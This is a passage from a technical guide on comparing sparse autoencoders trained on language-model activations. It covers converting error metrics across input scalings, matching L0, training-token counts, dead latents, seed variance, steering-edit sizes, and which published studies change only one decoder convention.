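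In the logged numbers, A seems better than B on both measures at the same L0. Folding A's column lengths into the encoder multiplies its code by 5, and undoing the input scale divides the code by 0.5, which gives $(2.5,\ 0.6)$. Undoing the input scale also doubles A's error in each coordinate, so its squared error quadruples, and B is better on both measures after conversion.

Dividing the squared error by the squared length of the input would have revealed the problem without any conversion, since that ratio is 0.7% for A and 0.4% for B in either set of units. A constant input scale doesn't affect the share of variance explained either. Whitening the inputs, which rescales them to have equal variance in every direction, does change that share, so the outputs of an autoencoder trained on whitened inputs should be mapped back to the original coordinates before the error is measured.

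L1 values are still hard to compare after conversion. Anthropic warns that its own L1 figures depend on how it normalised the activations. They are also not comparable between layers whose activations have different norms.

### Comparing curves instead of single points

Karvonen and colleagues trained each type of autoencoder on the same data in the same order, aiming for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The types that rely on a sparsity penalty can miss these targets, so even a well-controlled experiment may not produce two autoencoders with equal L0.

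Autoencoders trained with the same penalty coefficient can also differ in L0. In Anthropic's April 2024 results for small models, a coefficient of 5 gave an L0 of 39 on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, 70 on an MLP layer of a four-layer model and 33 on that model's residual stream. Labels on released files are also too coarse for matching L0. According to the model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, "medium" autoencoders have a target L0 between 30 and 60, and the exact value is in each configuration file.

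Interpolation makes it possible to compare autoencoders with different L0. In the one-layer model, Anthropic's autoencoders had a normalised error of 0.066 at an L0 of 39 and 0.131 at an L0 of 20. A straight line between these points on logarithmic axes gives an error of about 0.086 at an L0 of 30. A competing autoencoder with an L0 of 30 and an error of 0.08 would therefore do better than Anthropic's at the same L0, as estimated by this line, even though its error is higher than the 0.066 measured at an L0 of 39.

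L0 can also change a lot when the error and L1 value barely do. Anthropic saw cases where training half as many latents for twice as long changed both by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. It did not explain the drop, but very weak latents could produce it. Suppose 70 latents each contribute 1 to a reconstruction and another 30 each contribute 0.01, all in perpendicular directions. Switching off the weak ones lowers L0 from 100 to 70, but reduces the total activation by only 0.4% and adds about 0.003 to the squared error, for an input whose squared length is about 70. It is therefore useful to report a second count of only the latents whose contribution $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$ exceeds a small cutoff.

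L0 is an average over tokens, so two autoencoders with the same L0 can distribute their activity across latents very differently. In Anthropic's June 2024 comparison, a gated autoencoder with an L0 of 37 had 4,998 latents that were active on more than one token in 1,000, while a standard one with an L0 of 38 had 360.

### Training data and evaluation text

Differences in training length can outweigh any effect of the decoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains its own autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on about 50 million tokens and also evaluates Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens at the widths evaluated. Because the Gemma Scope autoencoders had 80 to 160 times as much data, a difference in score is weak evidence about the decoders. The study's BatchTopK and matryoshka baselines are a closer match because they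 were trained on the same number of tokens as its own autoencoders.

The evaluation text should suit both autoencoders, since they may have been trained on different kinds of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues left the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text out of training, and *Qwen-Scope* left out activations with extreme lengths, which occurred mostly on first tokens. An autoencoder trained without such tokens may fail badly on them. Including them could also inflate the variance explained by an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce massive activations. The simplest approach is to exclude these tokens from the main comparison for both autoencoders and report the results on them separately.

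The increase in loss also depends on where the autoencoder is placed. Lieberum and colleagues found that, for a similar share of unexplained variance, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the language model more than replacing the output of an MLP or attention layer. They suggest this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, while a single layer adds only a small part of it. Comparing the increase in loss across these locations would therefore mostly measure the effect of location.

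Some releases also include autoencoders trained with a different objective. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of theirs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. These versions should increase the model's loss less, whatever their decoder conventions.

### Counting the latents that are alive

Two dictionaries of the same nominal size can have very different numbers of usable columns. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoder had 34 million latents, but 65% were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. If a new decoder convention keeps more latents alive, lower error may come from having more usable columns rather than from better individual columns.

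That can still be an advantage. To separate the two effects, one can compare autoencoders at equal nominal width and again at equal numbers of live latents. The weight-decay experiment in the section on added constraints did not include the second comparison.

Both counts of dead latents need to use the same definition, including the same number of test tokens. An autoencoder tested on one million tokens will seem to have more dead latents than the same autoencoder tested on 10 million, because latents for rare features have fewer chances to activate.

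### Lower error and better features

Lower reconstruction error does not prove that an autoencoder has found better directions. Anthropic points out that reducing shrinkage can lower the error substantially without changing the directions.

One check is to keep the same latents active in each autoencoder, refit their activations without a penalty and compare the errors again. In the worked example, the errors of A and B both fall to zero, because two columns that point in different directions can reconstruct any vector in the plane. B's lower squared error therefore came from its encoder, and we cannot tell from this input alone which autoencoder has the correct columns. With realistic dictionaries, an error gap that remains after the refit comes from the columns or from the choice of active latents.

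The true features of synthetic data are known, so we can measure how many of them an autoencoder recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) with 128 true features, in which TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. A larger $k$ allows more columns in every reconstruction and normally reduces the error, so choosing the autoencoder with the lowest error could have selected the worse dictionary.

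Some popular benchmarks do not measure decoder quality. Sparse probing, for example, trains a classifier on a few latents to measure how well they detect a known concept. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes, the method uses only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder's columns does not change the score. The shuffled autoencoder would reconstruct its inputs very badly, and steering with one of its latents would add the column of another. Shuffling the columns is a useful control for any proposed test of decoder quality, because a test that gives the same score before and after cannot help choose between decoders.

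### Seeds and edits

Single runs of two variants may differ by no more than two runs of the same variant with different seeds. Suppose three runs of one variant have errors of 0.120, 0.122 and 0.124, and three runs of another have 0.118, 0.121 and 0.125. The averages differ by less than 0.001, while the runs within each variant differ by several times as much, so there is no basis for preferring either variant.

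In Delisle and Tan's default setup, one seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Using the same data order for both variants removes one source of noise from the comparison. Repeated runs are often unavailable for downloaded autoencoders, but McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders trained with extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 in several of their series. These give a rough idea of how much a score varies by chance.

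For a fair comparison, edits in the two autoencoders must move the activation the same distance in the language model's original activation space. In the worked example, a strength of 1 in autoencoder A moves the scaled activation by 5, which is a distance of 10 before scaling. The same strength in B moves the activation by only 1. Comparing them at equal strength would therefore test a much larger edit in A, and a stronger effect might come from the edit's size rather than a better direction.

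The comparison should cover several distances, use the same method and examples to select latents from both autoencoders, and include random directions of equal length as a control.

### What published comparisons have isolated

Few published experiments change only one decoder convention. The table separates those that do from those that change several things at once.

| Comparison | What changed | One change at a time? |
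|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU | unit-norm constraint | yes |
| *Size Doesn't Matter*, ablations | encoder or decoder normalisation | yes |
| Simon and colleagues, centring | starting value of the bias | yes |
| Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK | orthogonality penalty | yes |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | column rule, penalty, initialisation, biases, input scaling, resampling | no |
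| Anthropic, June 2024 | activation function, column rule, amount of tuning | no |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gated | penalty, training of the decoder | no |
| Jedryszek and Crook, MNIST | initialisation, column rule | no |

The ablations in *Size Doesn't Matter* start from the SAEBench recipe with BatchTopK and an average of 80 active latents. The paper's main proposal is an encoder that responds to the cosine between the input and each encoder row, with a learned parameter that controls how much the input's length matters. Training collapses with a pure cosine. An input and a copy twice as long have the same cosines and therefore the same code, but the decoder has to return two different vectors. This problem concerns the encoder's normalisation, so it is not an argument against unit-norm decoder columns.

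In Anthropic's June 2024 comparison, the researchers had, unusually, spent more effort tuning the standard autoencoders than the TopK and gated ones, yet both newer types had lower error at a given L0. This difference in tuning makes the newer types' advantage more convincing, but it does not help isolate the effect of the rule for column norms, which also differed between the two newer types.

Two more groups of runs would be enough to separate the effects of the two changes in Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST experiment. One group would use tied initialisation with free columns, and the other untied initialisation with unit-norm columns. Comparing all four groups would also show whether the effect of either choice depends on the other. The same design would work on language model activations, preferably with a small dictionary so that it is practical to repeat the runs over several seeds and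 sparsity levels.
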